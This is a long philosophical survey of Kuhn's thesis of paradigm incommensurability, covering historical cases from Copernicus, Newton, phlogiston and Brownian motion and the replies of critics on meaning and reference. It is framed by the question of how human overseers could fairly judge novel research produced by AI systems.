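# Paradigm incommensurability and judging work from a new conceptual framework

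## What Kuhn claimed, and the question it raises about overseeing AI

In the philosophy of science, incommensurability is the lack of a common measure between rival paradigms, the frameworks of theory, method and standards that scientific communities work within. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and then a philosopher of science, made the idea famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists on either side of a great change of theory disagree about the facts and also about which problems matter, what the key words mean and what would count as a good solution, so neither side can prove its case to the other. Philosophers have disputed the thesis ever since. It matters whenever people trained in one framework have to judge work done in another, as humans may have to do with research by AI systems.

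### Paradigms, normal science and revolutions

Kuhn spent the academic year 1958–59 among social scientists and noticed that they often argued over which problems and methods were legitimate, while physicists, chemists and astronomers seldom did. He attributed this difference to paradigms, by which he meant achievements, such as Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's chemistry, that a whole community recognises and that supply it, for a time, with model problems and solutions. By working through such achievements, students learn the field's laws, how to use its instruments, and what counts as good work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, Kuhn used the word loosely, sometimes for the model solution alone and sometimes for everything a community shares. The broad sense matters most for questions of judgement, so here a paradigm means the shared theories, model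 solutions, methods and standards that guide a scientific community.

Normal science is research that solves problems within an accepted paradigm. Kuhn compared the scientist who does it to someone working on a chess problem, who blames a failed move on the move and never doubts the rules. An anomaly is a result that violates what the paradigm led scientists to expect, and scientists mostly set anomalies aside or explain them away. Kuhn thought this sensible because every theory has unsolved puzzles. If each misfit were a ground for rejection, scientists would have to reject all theories all the time.

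Sometimes, though, anomalies pile up in places that matter, and the community loses confidence. Kuhn called this a crisis. It leads to a scientific revolution if an incompatible paradigm replaces all or part of the old one. Revolutions can be small, and the same episode can look like a revolution to one group of scientists but not to another. In Kuhn's example, astronomers could accept X-rays as an addition to knowledge, but for physicists who worked on radiation or cathode rays, the discovery broke their paradigm.

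The standard example is the word "planet". In the system of Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, the earth stood still at the centre and the planets travelled around it, so the sun and moon were planets and the earth was not. In 1543 Copernicus proposed that the planets travel around the sun, which meant that the earth was a planet and the sun was not. As Kuhn describes it, the Copernicans changed what "planet" meant, not just which bodies counted as planets, so that the word would still mark a useful distinction among the heavenly bodies. Kuhn made a similar point about the people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved. Part of what they meant by "earth" was a body fixed in place, so the claim was absurd in their sense of the word.

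### A word from geometry

Euclid called two magnitudes commensurable if the same unit measures both. The side and diagonal of a square are not commensurable. Suppose a unit fits a whole number of times into each, *m* times into the side and *n* times into the diagonal, and choose the largest such unit, so that *m* and *n* share no factor. Pythagoras's theorem gives *n*² = 2*m*², so *n*² is even. Then *n* is also even and equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. Substituting gives *m*² = 2*k*², so *m* is even too. But then *m* and *n* share the factor 2, which is a contradiction, so no common unit exists. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is visibly longer and a mathematician can calculate its ratio to the side (about 1.414) to any number of decimal places.

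Kuhn encountered incommensurability before he had a word for it. As a graduate student in the 1940s, he read Aristotle's physics and found passages that looked like plain blunders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the text suddenly made sense to him once he stopped reading modern meanings into it. "Motion" in Aristotle includes growth, decay and other kinds of change as well as movement from place to place, and many of the apparent blunders came from reading the word in its narrower modern sense.

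By 1962 Kuhn was using "incommensurability" to cover three differences between paradigms. One is a difference over which problems a theory must solve and what standards it must meet. Followers of Aristotle and of Descartes expected a theory of motion to explain what makes bodies attract each other. Newton's theory only stated that they do, and many of his contemporaries rejected it for that reason.

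Paradigms also differ in their concepts. A new paradigm keeps much of the old vocabulary but uses it in new ways. Kuhn's best-known example is mass, which is conserved in Newton's physics and convertible with energy in Einstein's. Physicists can derive equations from relativity that look exactly like Newton's laws if the bodies move slowly compared with light. Kuhn replied that the symbols in those equations still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass. The derivation explains why Newton's laws worked so well, but in his view it does not make them a special case of relativity.

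The last difference is that supporters of rival paradigms work, in some sense, in different worlds. This is the hardest difference to pin down, and Kuhn admitted that he could not fully explain it. When an Aristotelian watched a stone swing on a string, he saw a heavy body held back from falling, while Galileo saw a pendulum. Kuhn meant that training had shaped what each man picked out, not that scientists see whatever they please, since both men were looking at the same stone.

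A dispute between two French chemists around 1800 illustrates all of this. Joseph Proust held that the ingredients of a chemical compound always combine in fixed proportions by weight, and Claude Berthollet denied it. Berthollet counted solutions as compounds, so he could treat salt water, which can contain more or less salt, as a counterexample. Proust counted solutions as mixtures, so his claim did not apply to them. Both had impressive experiments, but Kuhn judged that no further experiment could have settled the dispute, because they disagreed about which experiments were about compounds.

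John Dalton's atomic theory, in which atoms combine in simple whole-number ratios, eventually persuaded most chemists. It made fixed proportions part of what a chemical combination is and revealed patterns in figures that chemists already had. They had recorded the two oxides of carbon as 56 and 72 per cent oxygen by weight. Expressed Dalton's way, as the weight of oxygen per unit weight of carbon, the same results are 1.3 and 2.6, which makes the two-to-one ratio obvious. Berthollet was never persuaded, and Kuhn did not think logic required him to be.

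The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, for some years Kuhn's colleague at Berkeley, also used the term in print the same year, in "Explanation, Reduction and Empiricism". He applied it only to concepts, calling two theories incommensurable when their terms differ so much in meaning that no statement of one follows from or contradicts any statement of the other. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled that he had used the word more broadly than Feyerabend, who had made more sweeping claims for it.

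Ludwik Fleck, a Polish bacteriologist, wrote about incommensurability before Kuhn did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fleck used the German word *inkommensurabel* in 1927 to describe the difference between medical and scientific thinking, and again in a 1935 book to compare an old concept of disease with the one that replaced it. Kuhn came across the book around 1950 and acknowledged his debt to it in the preface to his 1962 book. Fleck thought that meanings shift gradually all the time, whereas Kuhn in 1962 limited radical shifts to revolutions. If Fleck was right, difficulty in judging unfamiliar work comes in degrees and can arise without a revolution.

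### Standards and taxonomies

Philosophers now usually distinguish two theses that Kuhn at first combined. Methodological incommensurability is the lack of shared standards that determine which of two rival theories is better. Kuhn thought that all scientists value certain qualities in a theory, such as accuracy and simplicity, but that they can apply and weigh these values differently. Taxonomic incommensurability is a failure of translation between theories that sort the same things into conflicting kinds.

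Most of Kuhn's later work was about taxonomy. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) based incommensurability on the no-overlap principle, which says that two terms for kinds of thing may not share members unless one kind falls wholly within the other. For example, "dog" and "mammal" may share members because every dog is a mammal, but "dog" and "cat" may not. Ptolemy's planets were the moon, Mercury, Venus, the sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The Copernican planets are Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Five bodies are on both lists, and neither list contains the other. A Ptolemaic astronomer therefore cannot just add the Copernican kind to the existing vocabulary, because Mars would belong to both kinds and would have to circle the earth as a member of one and the sun as a member of the other. The astronomer has to rebuild that part of the vocabulary to include the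 new kind.

Everyday languages have the same trouble on a small scale. "The cat sat on the mat," an example Kuhn took from the linguist John Lyons, has no exact French equivalent. French divides floor coverings differently (*tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette*), so no one French sentence fits exactly the same cases. People still learn French, and a historian can likewise learn Ptolemy's vocabulary and think in it. Kuhn called such a person a bilingual, as opposed to a translator. The drawback is that bilinguals must always keep in mind which community they are speaking to.

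Scholars disagree about what became of Kuhn's older thesis about standards. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, held that Kuhn's later account has little in common with his original one, though Kuhn himself thought he had only made the original insight more exact. Marletta (2013), in *Truth and Historicism in Kuhn's Thesis of Methodological Incommensurability*, points to a 1983 footnote in which Kuhn said he would no longer speak of differing methods and standards, except where they follow from learning a different language. Marletta argues that the methodological thesis survives in this dependent form. When judging new work, it is useful to separate differences in language from differences in standards, because they call for different remedies. A judge who cannot follow a new vocabulary can learn it, but one who already understands it may still reject the work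 because they care more about simplicity than scope.

### Comparison without a common measure

Many early critics, including Imre Lakatos, Hilary Putnam and Dudley Shapere, took "incommensurable" to mean "incomparable", which would mean that nobody could have a good reason to prefer a new paradigm to an old one and that scientific revolutions were mass conversions. Kuhn spent decades rejecting this reading. In a 1969 postscript he complained that philosophers said he believed that rival camps cannot communicate at all and choose theories on personal and subjective grounds. In 1983 he returned to the term's geometric meaning, in a passage that Marletta quotes: "lack of a common measure does not make comparison impossible." In 1990 he still insisted that incommensurability, properly understood, is far from the threat to rational evaluation people had taken it to be.

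Kuhn claimed that debates over paradigms don't work like mathematical proofs. In mathematics, the parties accept the premises and rules of inference beforehand, so they can settle a disagreement by retracing the steps until one of them has to admit a mistake. Scientists who argue over paradigms may retrace the steps and find that they differ about what a rule means or where it applies. From then on, Kuhn wrote, they have to persuade each other. They have good reasons to offer, and in time those reasons usually win over most of the community. By his account, few chemists of the period took more than a decade to conclude that Lavoisier's theory fitted the observations better than Joseph Priestley's. But two scientists who weigh the same reasons differently can reach opposite conclusions without either making an error.

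Kuhn did rule out comparing theories across a revolution by how close they are to the truth. He thought a theory could be more accurate, simpler or wider in scope than its rival without being any closer to the truth, and he came to doubt that "closer to the truth" means anything in such comparisons. Many philosophers reject that part of his view, but the worry about biased judges depends only on the more modest claim that a competent and honest judge can reject the better theory without breaking any rule.

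### The question about overseers

An overseer is a person or institution that judges an AI system's work in order to train the system, approve it or act on its output. In training, the overseer's approval can serve as a reward, which makes the system more likely to produce whatever was approved. Suppose AI systems come to do superhuman science, meaning research beyond what the best human experts could produce, and state some of it in concepts no human community uses. An overseer who judges this work by the standards of their own paradigm may make a false rejection, which is turning down correct work. A system trained on many such verdicts would learn to keep to ideas people already hold. An overseer who relaxes those standards risks false acceptance, which is approving incorrect work, perhaps because it is impressive and hard to follow. Kuhn's thesis alone doesn't establish how likely either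 mistake is, since he described communities that argue among themselves for years, and an overseer may have to decide in an afternoon.

This report begins with the philosophical argument, covering Kuhn's case that standards change along with paradigms and his critics' replies about meaning and standards. It then turns to formal models of theory choice, which make precise how far shared criteria can settle a choice between rivals. The main historical case is continental drift, which geologists rejected for decades and later accepted. The history also includes new frameworks that scientists were right to reject, because mistaken rejections alone would give a one-sided picture. Statistical studies and experiments follow, showing how experts judge novel work across many cases. The report then covers the reception of scientific results that AI systems have already produced, which is the most direct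 evidence but has the shortest record. It ends with arguments about oversight and which safeguards would help, since these draw on all the earlier evidence.

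## The argument that standards of judgement change with the paradigm

Kuhn thought that students absorb a paradigm's theory, methods and standards together, usually without being able to separate them, because they learn what counts as good work from its model solutions. When the theory is replaced, the standards are therefore likely to change too. His 1962 argument has four steps.

1. A paradigm settles which problems a science has to solve. Scientists who accept it treat some questions as central, and pass others to a different field or call them unscientific.
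2. It thereby settles what counts as a solution, as opposed to speculation or wordplay.
3. Supporters of rival paradigms therefore apply somewhat different tests. Each paradigm more or less meets the tests of its own supporters and falls short on a few of its opponents' tests.
4. Anyone who defends a paradigm by its success on its own supporters' tests has assumed that those are the right tests. Arguments between paradigms are therefore partly circular.

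Kuhn thought these arguments were only partly circular. He compared the disputes to political revolutions, in which the parties disagree about the institutions that would normally settle a disagreement, but he allowed that the two scientific camps share some premises and values. He claimed only that these are not extensive enough to force a decision. He also thought a circular argument could persuade, because it shows outsiders what research would be like if they joined. Even if everyone applied the same tests, he argued, scientists would still have to decide which problems matter more, because no paradigm solves all its problems and no two leave the same ones unsolved.

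Some philosophers resisted the argument by denying that old and new theories conflict. They held that Newton's theory, properly understood, only ever covered the conditions in which physicists had tested it, and that it still works in those conditions. Kuhn replied that the same reasoning would save any theory that had ever worked, including the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists before Lavoisier believed burning bodies give off. Scientists who claimed nothing beyond past tests would also never meet an anomaly, since a result is anomalous only if their theory led them to expect something else.

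### Newton and the cause of gravity

Kuhn's main example is the complaint that Newton never explained why bodies attract each other. The complaint rested on a standard that was then fairly new. Aristotelians had said that a stone falls because its nature drives it towards the centre of the universe. Before Newton was born, the leaders of the new science had dismissed such explanations as empty words. Molière made fun of a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency". A proper explanation could now refer only to the size, shape, position and motion of tiny particles, which affect each other by contact. Many scientists therefore preferred to say that opium particles are round and soothe the nerves.

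The standard Newton's critics applied had helped to produce his own mechanics. If particles act only by contact, then how collisions change their motion becomes an important problem. Descartes posed this problem, and Huygens, Wren and Wallis took it further. Newton built their results into his laws of motion. But his law of gravity had every particle of matter attracting every other across empty space, and by the same standard this was no better an explanation than the stone's tendency to fall.

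Newton and many of his successors tried hard to find a mechanical cause for gravity, while others rejected his theory because it lacked one. Physicists could not do without the *Principia*, but they could not find a mechanical cause either, so they gradually dropped the requirement. By about 1750 almost all of them treated attraction as a basic property of matter, which a theory of motion no longer had to explain. Philosophers now call this a Kuhn loss, meaning a problem that the old paradigm solved, or required scientists to solve, and that the new one drops.

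The loss brought gains in the study of electricity. By the 1740s, people who studied electricity could speak of an attractive "virtue" in the electric fluid without inviting ridicule. Once they studied electrical attraction at a distance in its own right, they could recognise charging by induction, in which a charged body electrifies another without touching it. Benjamin Franklin's account of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, depended on recognising this effect.

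In the twentieth century physicists returned to the old question of what causes gravitational attraction, and general relativity attributed the attraction to the curvature of space and time. Chemistry followed a similar course. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do by holding that every metal contains phlogiston. Lavoisier's theory offered no alternative explanation, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not fault a theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. Quantum mechanics later let them explain many of those qualities.

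Kuhn cited these reversals against the idea that science had simply raised its standards. If asking for the cause of gravity had been a confusion, Einstein could not have answered the question. The history is good evidence that a community can change its mind about which problems a theory must solve, but weaker evidence that the two sides shared no basis for judgement. Kuhn thought that Newton's success in predicting astronomical measurements was probably the main reason his theory won, and a follower of Descartes could check those predictions as well as anyone. The dispute over causes helped delay the theory's general acceptance, which on the Continent took more than half a century after the *Principia* appeared in 1687.

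### Why early evidence tends to favour the old theory

Even where both sides apply the same tests, a new paradigm often starts with the weaker record. Copernicus destroyed an accepted explanation of how things move on earth and offered no replacement. Until chemists discovered what water is made of, the burning of hydrogen counted strongly for phlogiston and against Lavoisier. Supporters of an established theory can also adapt it, as Tycho Brahe did when he kept the earth at the centre in a system geometrically equivalent to Copernicus's. Kuhn concluded that science would have had very few revolutions if hard-headed judges had looked only at which side solved more problems. The first supporters of a new paradigm have to rely on its promise, sometimes only because they find it beautiful. Kuhn added that such supporters often turn out to have been misled.

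Kuhn therefore did not regard lifelong resistance to a new paradigm as a breach of scientific standards. Copernicus's theory made few converts for almost a century after his death, Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory, and Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Kuhn thought there was no proof to accept in such cases, although people usually cite them to show that scientists are too stubborn to accept proof. He also thought such resistance was useful, since scientists who trust a paradigm push it far enough to find out exactly where it fails.

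When the evidence doesn't settle a question, other factors, such as the author's reputation, can influence the judgement. Kuhn recounts that Lord Rayleigh, already an eminent physicist, submitted a paper on paradoxes of electrodynamics to the British Association. His name was accidentally left off, and the Association rejected the paper as the work of some "paradoxer". It accepted the paper with profuse apologies once it learned who had written it.

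### Five criteria that guide a choice without dictating it

To answer critics who thought his account left no room for good reasons, Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, named five qualities that scientists look for in a theory:

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with the results of existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
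- Scope: its consequences reach well beyond what its authors designed it to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relations among known ones.

He agreed entirely with the traditional view that such criteria play a vital role. But he argued that scientists can disagree about what a criterion means in a given case, and that the criteria can conflict with each other.

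Both difficulties arose in the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. Accuracy could not settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system did better on consistency, because a moving earth contradicted the physics of the day, which explained falling stones, water pumps and drifting clouds by assuming that the earth stands still at the centre.

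Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in one sense but not in another. Astronomers spent their time calculating where a planet would be on a given date, which took about the same labour in both systems. Copernicus's was simpler only for explaining the broad pattern of the motions, ignoring exact positions. For example, Mars sometimes seems to stop and move backwards against the stars. Ptolemy explained this by having Mars move on a small circle whose centre travels round the earth on a large one. Copernicus needed only one circle for Mars, because in his system the earth moves too, and Mars seems to move backwards when the earth overtakes it on the inside.

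By that count, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. This kind of simplicity mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo, but Kuhn thought it was not the kind most natural to a professional astronomer, whose job was to compute positions. An astronomer who found Copernicus's system no simpler than Ptolemy's was therefore not mistaken.

Scientists who agree on what the criteria mean may still weigh them differently. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, and the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another, so chemists who cared only about accuracy still had to decide where accuracy mattered more. In 1969 Kuhn gave the example of early quantum theory, which was accurate but inconsistent. Einstein found the inconsistency intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected normal research to resolve it.

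This is the background to Kuhn's often quoted remark of 1969 that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory-choice". By an algorithm he meant a procedure that leads everyone who applies it properly to the same decision. Criteria that worked as rules would supply one. Kuhn's criteria work as values, which influence a decision without dictating it, much as two people can both prize honesty and kindness and still disagree about what to tell a sick friend. (The philosopher Samir Okasha later drew a harsher conclusion from Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, to which *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* is a reply.)

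Kuhn thought that this kind of disagreement helps a community. Most new theories turn out to be wrong, so a field would soon collapse if all its members embraced every new theory, but it would hardly ever change if they all refused. If scientists weigh the criteria differently, a few can try out a new theory while the rest carry on with the old one. This protection depends on many judges deciding separately, so a single overseer cannot provide it.

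### Feyerabend's case against protecting the old theory

A related worry led Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, to attack the rule that a new theory is admissible only if it contains the theories already in use in its field, or is at least consistent with them. Many philosophers and physicists took this rule for granted. It followed from the leading accounts of explanation at the time, according to which a new theory explains an old one if scientists can deduce the old one from it.

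It is common sense that a better theory should keep what the old one got right, but the rule can exclude theories that do so. Scientists have only ever tested part of a theory, and only to a limited precision, so a new theory T can agree with the old theory T′ wherever experiments have confirmed T′ and differ from it elsewhere. Every observation that supports T′ then supports T equally, yet the rule still excludes T, only because T′ came first.

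Newton's theory would have failed this test. It implies that the planets disturb each other's orbits slightly, so it contradicts Kepler's laws of planetary motion, even though the two give very similar results.

If the theories are incommensurable, nobody can meet the demand to deduce the old theory's successes from the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Feyerabend's view with the sentence "The ball fell down". An Aristotelian takes this to mean that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while a Newtonian takes it to mean that gravity pulled the ball towards the earth's centre of mass. The Newtonian can predict the same event but cannot deduce the Aristotelian's statement about it.

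The argument is compatible with a more modest requirement, which Feyerabend himself stated, that a new theory must agree with the old one as far as tests have confirmed the old one. For theories that share no vocabulary, he suggested checking this with an imaginary robot that has no sense organs, only the theory and a description of the starting conditions. If the robot reacts to its surroundings exactly as trained observers do, the theory predicts well there, whatever its terms mean. Feyerabend admitted that this criterion is somewhat arbitrary because it privileges the observers, whose own behaviour depends partly on the theories they believe.

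Feyerabend's most important charge was that scientists who follow the rule miss evidence against the old theory. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. According to the second law of thermodynamics in its original strict form, no device can keep turning heat from surroundings at a single temperature into motion. A Brownian particle does this. To show it directly, an experimenter would have had to track the particle's exact movements, calculate the energy it gained and the energy it spent against the liquid's resistance, and then measure a matching loss of heat in the liquid. Feyerabend argued that nobody could make these measurements.

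The refutation came instead through a rival, the kinetic theory, in which heat is the random motion of molecules and the second law holds only statistically. In 1905 Einstein used the kinetic theory to calculate how far the particles should typically drift in a given time, and Jean Perrin's experiments confirmed the calculation. Anyone who applied the rule would already have rejected the kinetic theory because it contradicted the strict second law. Feyerabend quotes the physicist Ernst Mach as doubting the mechanical theory of heat for much the same reason.

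Feyerabend counted Perrin's result as a test between incommensurable theories, since "temperature" and "entropy" mean different things in each. He held that the result could not formally contradict the older theory but still favoured the kinetic theory, which had led physicists to expect a specific pattern of motion that the older theory could not explain.

The philosopher Ronald Laymon objected that physicists neither needed a rival theory, nor thought they needed one, to justify descriptions of Brownian motion that directly refute thermodynamics. *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988) sides with Feyerabend. It argues that nobody had refuted the second law before the kinetic theory's predictions came true, and that nobody could have done so unless some rival theory succeeded. Even if Laymon is right, the rule would have barred the kinetic theory before Perrin could test it, which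 is a serious fault in a rule that its defenders justified by appeal to experience.

### Three claims of different strength

People who cite Kuhn on standards may have any of three claims in mind:

- Rival paradigms have no shared standards.
- They have shared standards, but these do not settle the choice, so two competent scientists can apply all of them correctly and still disagree.
- They have shared standards that do settle the choice, but only late, after enough results have accumulated.

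Whether rival paradigms share standards matters in practice to anyone who has to judge new work. If they share none, further evidence gives a sceptic no reason to reconsider. Shared standards, even if they settle the choice late, allow scientists to correct a wrong rejection, provided that somebody keeps working on the rejected theory.

In 1962 Kuhn came close to saying that there are no shared standards. He wrote that no external standards could show whether science had gained or lost by dropping the demand for a cause of gravity, and that in choosing a paradigm there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". Sankey, in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, reads the book as suggesting that standards are internal to a paradigm, so any verdict depends on the paradigm the judge already accepts. But Kuhn remarked in the same chapter that the two sides share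 some values, though not enough of them, so the 1962 text also supports the reading that shared standards exist but fail to settle the choice.

By 1969 Kuhn plainly held that scientists share standards that do not settle the choice between theories, and he built the 1977 essay around that claim. In the 1969 postscript he also claimed that the choice is settled late. As arguments accumulate and the new theory meets one challenge after another, he wrote, "only blind stubbornness can at the end account for continued resistance." Part of the change comes from results that both sides can describe in the same words but only one side can explain. These are few at first but multiply if the new approach stays fruitful. Some scientists, especially those new to the field, then decide that its supporters must be doing something right and set out to learn how they do it.

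The remark about blind stubbornness seems to conflict with Kuhn's 1962 statement that a historian will never find a point at which resistance becomes illogical or unscientific. He repeated that statement in 1977 and did not withdraw it. The two are compatible if resistance becomes unreasonable gradually. No single experiment made Priestley's defence of phlogiston unreasonable, yet Kuhn thought in 1962 that Priestley had been unreasonable to hold out as long as he did. Kuhn also thought that there is no fixed rule for weighing arguments against counter-arguments, so scientists in the middle of a dispute have to judge for themselves how close it is to ending.

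## The critics' replies on meaning and on standards

Some of Kuhn's critics argued that rival scientists understand each other well enough to compare their theories, even when key words change meaning. Others argued that scientists share standards that can settle which theory is better. The question of meaning comes first, since nobody can apply a standard to a theory they don't understand.

### Whether anyone could recognise an untranslatable rival

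A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts through which people organise their experience. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that nobody could make sense of schemes differing as radically as Kuhn seemed to suppose. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he identified schemes with languages and held that two languages express the same scheme if people can translate between them. Schemes therefore differ only where translation fails. He asked whether translation could fail completely, and then whether it could fail in part.

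If explorers meet creatures whose noises nobody can translate, they need some criterion other than translatability to call those noises a language. Davidson found two candidates in the writings of Kuhn and others: a language organises the world, or it fits experience. But people can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, and a language that sorts things like shoes and shirts must pick out much the same objects as ours, so we could translate much of it. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so if a language is what fits experience, an alien scheme would be a set of mostly true sentences that nobody can translate. Davidson replied that we don't understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translating it. For example, to explain when "Schnee ist weiss" is true, an English speaker has to say that it is true if snow is white.

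Partial failure is a more realistic case. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and says "Look at that handsome yawl", the friend may have mistaken the boat, or may just use the word "yawl" differently. A listener who knows that the friend has good eyesight and a clear view will suspect that the friend uses the word differently. Anyone who interprets a stranger faces this problem with every sentence, because working out what people mean requires assumptions about what they believe. The interpreter has to start by assuming that the stranger is right about most things. Davidson called this policy charity and thought it unavoidable. The two can still disagree, but only if they agree about most things, and no principle settles whether a remaining difference lies in the stranger's concepts or beliefs.

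Hilary Putnam argued more bluntly in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that if we could match none of a seventeenth-century scientist's terms with ours, we would have to regard him as an animal making noises. Putnam called it "totally incoherent" to credit Galileo with incommensurable notions and then explain them in detail. Davidson had similarly complained that Kuhn is brilliant at describing science before a revolution but does so in the language used after it.

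Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, answered that both critics had mistaken the vocabulary of a theory for a whole language. A historian can use ordinary English to explain what earlier physicists meant by "impetus", and then show that Newton's principles provide no way to define it. Translation fails between two small parts of English, and the historian uses the rest of English to describe the failure. Sankey also denied that we must translate a language to recognise it as one, since people recognise codes before they break them. He rejected charity as a rule for reading scientific theories, because many past theories were badly wrong and a reader who tries to interpret them as true will misread them. Baldino (2007), in *Incommensurability and Interpretation*, likewise found no satisfactory way to use Davidson's argument against Kuhn and Feyerabend.

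Davidson allowed that breakdowns in translation make sense if they are local enough, and by 1983 Kuhn claimed only local ones. Davidson's argument therefore works against a position that Kuhn's early talk of different worlds suggested but that he later disowned. It undermines the claim that rival paradigms share no standards only to the extent that the claim depends on a complete breakdown of understanding. It has no bearing on whether shared standards settle a choice between paradigms, or how soon, because Davidson's interpreter finds out what a stranger believes, not whether the stranger is right.

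Charity is still useful to a judge in practice. If a capable scientist's paper seems full of elementary blunders, the reader should suspect that they have misread a word before concluding that the author is incompetent. Kuhn eventually came to suspect this of his own reading of Aristotle.

### Different descriptions of the same thing

Another reply relies on the difference between what a term means and what it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning but both refer to Venus, so someone who says that the morning star has an atmosphere contradicts someone who says that the evening star has none. Sankey (2006) explains in *Incommensurability* that the philosopher Israel Scheffler used this distinction to argue that theories can conflict even if their words differ in meaning, provided that the words refer to the same things.

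The reply depends on an account of how words keep their reference while theories change. Putnam and Saul Kripke supplied one, the causal theory of reference. Someone introduces a word in the presence of samples, and later speakers use it for anything of the same kind as the samples, even if the early descriptions were wrong. On this view, "gold" referred to the element with atomic number 79 long before anyone knew about atomic numbers.

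In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn agreed that the causal theory is nearly right for gold but denied that it works for water. Putnam held that "water" referred to H₂O in 1750, as it does now. But H₂O includes ice and steam, whereas chemists in 1750 thought that being liquid was essential to water. They reorganised their classification only in the 1780s, so that one substance could be solid, liquid or gas. A modern chemist can still pick out what chemists in 1750 called water, as H₂O molecules packed closely together in rapid relative motion. That description uses two properties where the causal theory needed one, and the theory does not determine which properties are essential.

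McDowell (2025) points out in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference* that Kuhn still thought the causal theory useful. He believed it could trace the individual bodies we call the earth, the moon and Mars through the Copernican revolution, though it could not do the same for the kind "planet". Copernicans and Ptolemaic astronomers could therefore disagree about where Mars would appear on a given night and check by looking.

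Hartry Field examined Kuhn's example of mass in "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference" (1973). Relativity has two quantities that Newton's word "mass" might refer to. A body's rest mass *m*₀ is the same for all observers. Its relativistic mass grows with its speed *v*, according to the formula *m* = *m*₀/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. Newtonians held that momentum is mass times velocity and that mass does not depend on who measures it. Relativistic mass satisfies only the first statement, and rest mass satisfies only the second.

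Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" had referred partly to relativistic mass and partly to rest mass. A Newtonian statement is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise has no definite truth value. Many are true on both, such as the statement that a body of greater mass needs more force for the same acceleration. At 30 kilometres a second, the earth's orbital speed, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no way to notice that his word was ambiguous.

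Philip Kitcher dealt with a harder case in "Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change" (1978). Priestley believed that air supports a fire by absorbing the phlogiston that the burning body gives off. In 1774 he heated a red compound of mercury and collected the gas we call oxygen. A candle burned in it with unusual vigour, so he decided that it was air with its phlogiston removed, which could absorb more phlogiston than ordinary air. He called it "dephlogisticated air".

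Kitcher proposed to decide use by use what Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" referred to. When Priestley meant the gas in his apparatus, he referred to oxygen. When he meant whatever is left after phlogiston leaves the air, he referred to nothing, because there is no phlogiston to remove. Giving the term the same reference in every use causes problems. If it always referred to whatever fits Priestley's description, it always referred to nothing, but he also reported breathing the gas and finding that his chest felt light afterwards, and that report was surely about something. If it always referred to oxygen, his theory becomes a set of strange remarks about oxygen. Kitcher's proposal lets historians count Priestley's reports as true and much of his theory as false, and it explains how Lavoisier could accept the reports while rejecting the theory.

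Kitcher's proposal requires historians to sort Priestley's uses of the term by what he intended to refer to. Priestley thought the gas in his apparatus was air without phlogiston, so in many sentences he presumably intended both. The method also relies on hindsight, because nobody in 1775 could have sorted the uses by whether they referred to oxygen.

Chemists at the time had a simpler way to make sure they were discussing the same gas. A chemist who rejected phlogiston could follow Priestley's recipe, collect the gas and test it. *Reference, natural kinds and elements* (2018) argues that chemists referred to a gas to give others practical access to it. "Dephlogisticated air" matched the rival names for oxygen almost exactly, even though phlogiston's opponents had no equivalent term for "dephlogisticated".

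Shared access of this kind is strong evidence against the claim that rival paradigms have no shared standards, because both camps could check the same reports for accuracy. But it did not settle the dispute early. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Kitcher grants that the two theories at first fitted the facts about equally well. He thought phlogiston lost because of evidence from the 1780s, especially weight measurements indicating that burning bodies absorb something instead of giving something off. The reference reply explains how chemists could come to agree, but it gives a chemist of 1775 no reason to prefer either theory. It also leaves open how much weight to give phlogiston's explanation of why metals resemble each other.

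### Kuhn's answer: learn the other language

*Kuhn on Translation* (2024) recounts that in the late 1960s and 1970s, Kuhn described scientists on either side of a revolution as members of different language communities who could work to become translators. He later decided that translation was the wrong model. He now defined it as replacing the words of a text with words from an existing language, without changing that language. He called what historians do with old science interpretation, which makes them bilingual, though they may still be unable to translate.

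In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn used this distinction against Kitcher, who had treated sameness of reference as the only test of a translation. Kuhn granted that a modern chemist can say what phlogiston chemists were referring to on various occasions. But "phlogiston" belonged to a group of terms that students had to learn together, including "principle" and "element" in their old senses. A translation that uses "oxygen" in one sentence and something else in the next gets the references right but hides why Priestley used one word throughout and what he expected to follow from it.

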